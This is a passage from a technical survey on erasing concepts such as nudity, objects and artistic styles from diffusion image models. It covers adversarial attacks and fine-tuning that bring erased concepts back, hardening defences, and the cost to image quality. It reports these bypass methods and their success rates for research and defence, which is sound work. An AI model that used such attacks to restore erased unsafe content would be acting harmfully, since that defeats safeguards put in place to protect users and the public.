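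A different attack, which learns a new word vector from pictures of the target, succeeded against AdvUnlearn 44% of the time for garbage truck, 48% for parachute, 24% for tench and 36% for church. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that this technique can also represent objects that the model never saw in training, so its success doesn't prove that a concept survived unlearning. The right control would be to run the same attack on a model retrained without the target.

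Newer results also differ widely between objects. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* reports that after R.A.C.E., a method designed to resist adversarial attacks, no more than 2% of plain prompts produced the target. The UnlearnDiffAtk attack raised the rate to 38% for both church and parachute, 14% for tench and 4% for garbage truck. Garbage truck had the lowest rate under attack but also the highest FID, at 26.1 compared with 17.0 to 19.9 for the other three.

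*AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the weakness to training on a single word. When ESD removed "nudity", the model's predictions for "nudity" and "naked" moved well away from the original model's, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" hardly changed. *AEGIS* therefore searches for an artificial word vector near the centre of the group of related meanings and uses it in ESD's formula in place of the concept's name. In the paper's test, this cut UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76% to 26%.

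### Training on unrelated pictures

A concept can also return without an attacker. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) removed automobiles, ships and birds together from Stable Diffusion v1.4. They then trained the edited model for 1,000 steps on a few pictures of other things, including trout, bees, roses and lobsters. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the removed objects before and after this training.

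| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| EraseDiff | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| ESD | 19.2% | 99.0% |
| ScissorHands | 39.9% | 99.9% |
| SalUn | 83.1% | 91.3% |
| SDD | 0.0% | 35.5% |
| MACE | 4.5% | 3.3% |
| UCE | 2.3% | 3.0% |

The extra training completely reversed EraseDiff's near-perfect removal. SalUn's row is weak evidence about revival, because SalUn had mostly failed to remove three objects at once before the extra training began, and its results varied greatly between runs. The celebrity test is better evidence. After SalUn removed 100 celebrities, a classifier recognised them in 36.3% of images, and training on ten other celebrities raised this to 93.9%.

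UCE and MACE, the two methods that kept removed objects from coming back, calculate at least part of their edit directly rather than by gradual training. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that UCE is stable because it maps the target's name straight onto a more general concept. MACE was less stable on celebrities, where recognition rose from 4.2% to 39.1%.

To explain why unrelated pictures are enough, they analyse a model in which a single matrix $W$ turns the noisy image into the noise prediction. They treat unlearning as complete when $W$ produces no output in the directions that make up the erased concept, or $P_CW=0$, where $P_C$ keeps only the part of a vector in those directions. They derive a lower bound on the gradient in those directions that grows with the overlap between the old concept and the new training data. But calculating the gradient directly gives

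$$P_C\nabla_W L=-2\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;P_C$$

which doesn't depend on the new pictures at all. The added noise has a component in every direction, so training on any picture teaches the model to predict noise in the erased directions again. However, if the new pictures contain nothing in those directions, the model learns to treat everything there as noise and remove it, so it still wouldn't draw the concept. The linear model therefore explains why the weights change but not why automobiles return. In a real network, unlearning may only have suppressed the concept, and a general push back towards ordinary denoising may undo the suppression.

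Training an edited model on the removed concept is a harsher test than unrelated training. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) added small trainable modules to edited models and trained them for 100 steps on pictures in Van Gogh's style. The style then appeared in 81.5% to 98.5% of images from models edited with ESD, UCE and two other methods, but in only 27.5% with AdvUnlearn. UCE's resistance to unrelated training evidently doesn't extend to training on the removed concept. Such training can also teach a model something new, so fast recovery only suggests that the old knowledge remained.

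### Hardening a model against revival

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tried to make removal last by adding a second round of training. For each layer, their method records the inputs that arise from prompts about a few retained concepts and finds the main directions in which those inputs vary. With $P$ as the projection onto those directions and $G$ as the gradient for the layer's weights, each hardening step uses

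$$G\leftarrow G-GP$$

Any input $r$ in those directions satisfies $Pr=r$, so $(G-GP)r=0$ and the layer's response to it stays the same. For ESD models, hardening still uses the ESD loss. The projection constrains only the 100 hardening steps, not training by a later user, so it can't guarantee that the concept stays removed.

To test whether the concept would come back, the researchers trained the hardened model on ten successive batches of pictures, moving from subjects close to the target to more distant ones. They counted the concept as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of the model's images and the CLIP score came close to the original model's. The table gives the checkpoint at which this first happened, from 0 to 9, and the highest recognition rate. Meta-Unlearning is a rival defence that simulates later training during unlearning.

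| | ESD-u alone | With projected gradients | With Meta-Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh's style | Checkpoint 6, 71.4% | No revival, 28.6% | Checkpoint 7, 35.2% |
| Golf ball | Checkpoint 1, 75.0% | Checkpoint 4, 40.0% | No revival, 22.5% |

Projected gradients worked better for the style, and Meta-Unlearning worked better for the object. Aladawi and colleagues think this is because the model encodes a style across many layers and an object more compactly. Later training can then restore the style in many ways, which a projection covering many directions can block. The object returns in a few predictable ways, which Meta-Unlearning can simulate during unlearning. But they tested only one style and one object, and they inferred the encoding from earlier research instead of measuring it. The style's peak of 28.6% is also only just below the threshold for revival.

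The choice of retained concepts affected how long protection lasted. Golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 when the retained concepts looked similar (ping-pong balls, pearls, marbles and eggs), but at checkpoint 2 when the retained concepts were other sports balls. With ESD-x, which changes only cross-attention, golf balls returned at checkpoint 4 with or without hardening. Aladawi and colleagues argue that ESD-x breaks the link between word and picture but leaves the visual knowledge in place, so later training only has to repair the link.

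### The cost of stronger removal

Removing a concept more thoroughly often damages the rest of the model. The next table combines results on nudity removal from Zhang and colleagues and Li and colleagues, who both tested their models with the UnlearnDiffAtk attack.

| Method | Attack success | FID on ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 16.7 |
| ESD on the U-Net | 73.2% | 18.2 |
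| ESD on the text encoder | 3.5% | 59.1 |
| AdvUnlearn on the text encoder | 21.1% | 19.3 |
| SalUn | 11.3% | 33.6 |
| ScissorHands | 7.0% | 128.5 |
| EraseDiff | 2.1% | 233.3 |
| STEREO | 14.1% | 18.3 |
| AEGIS | 8.5% | 17.4 |

Models unlearned with EraseDiff and ScissorHands resisted the attack because they had almost stopped working, producing similar images whatever the prompt. AdvUnlearn's retain term trades resistance to the attack for better performance on ordinary prompts. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the CLIP score, which measures how well images match those prompts, from 0.282 to 0.300, but also increased attack success from 13.2% to 36.6%.

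STEREO and AEGIS have low attack success and an FID close to the original model's, but FID can miss the damage to neighbour concepts that the trade-off bound predicts. In Wang and colleagues' object tests, STEREO held indirect recovery to 3.5% on average but did the most damage to neighbours. SalUn preserved 58.4% of neighbour performance, 30 points less than UCE, and its indirect recovery rate was slightly higher than UCE's, so the extra damage didn't bring better protection against indirect prompts.

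### Gaps in the evidence on masks and gradient reversal

SalUn resisted attacks well when it removed nudity, but its FID doubled. When it removed objects, FID rose by at most 2.2 points, but attacks succeeded far more often for every object except tench. None of these experiments compares SalUn with the same training using no mask or a random mask, so they can't show whether weight saliency makes a concept more or less likely to return. The hardening and Van Gogh retraining experiments didn't include SalUn.

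There is even less evidence on plain gradient reversal. The unfinished-image tests in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* include a baseline labelled GA, which probably stands for gradient ascent. The paper counts GA among the robust methods, but GA's accuracy on unrelated concepts was only about 52%, compared with 81.1% for HiRM-S. That would fit the collapse that reversal caused in smaller generators. ESD's recovery rates are a poor substitute for a direct test of gradient reversal, because ESD trains toward a fixed target.
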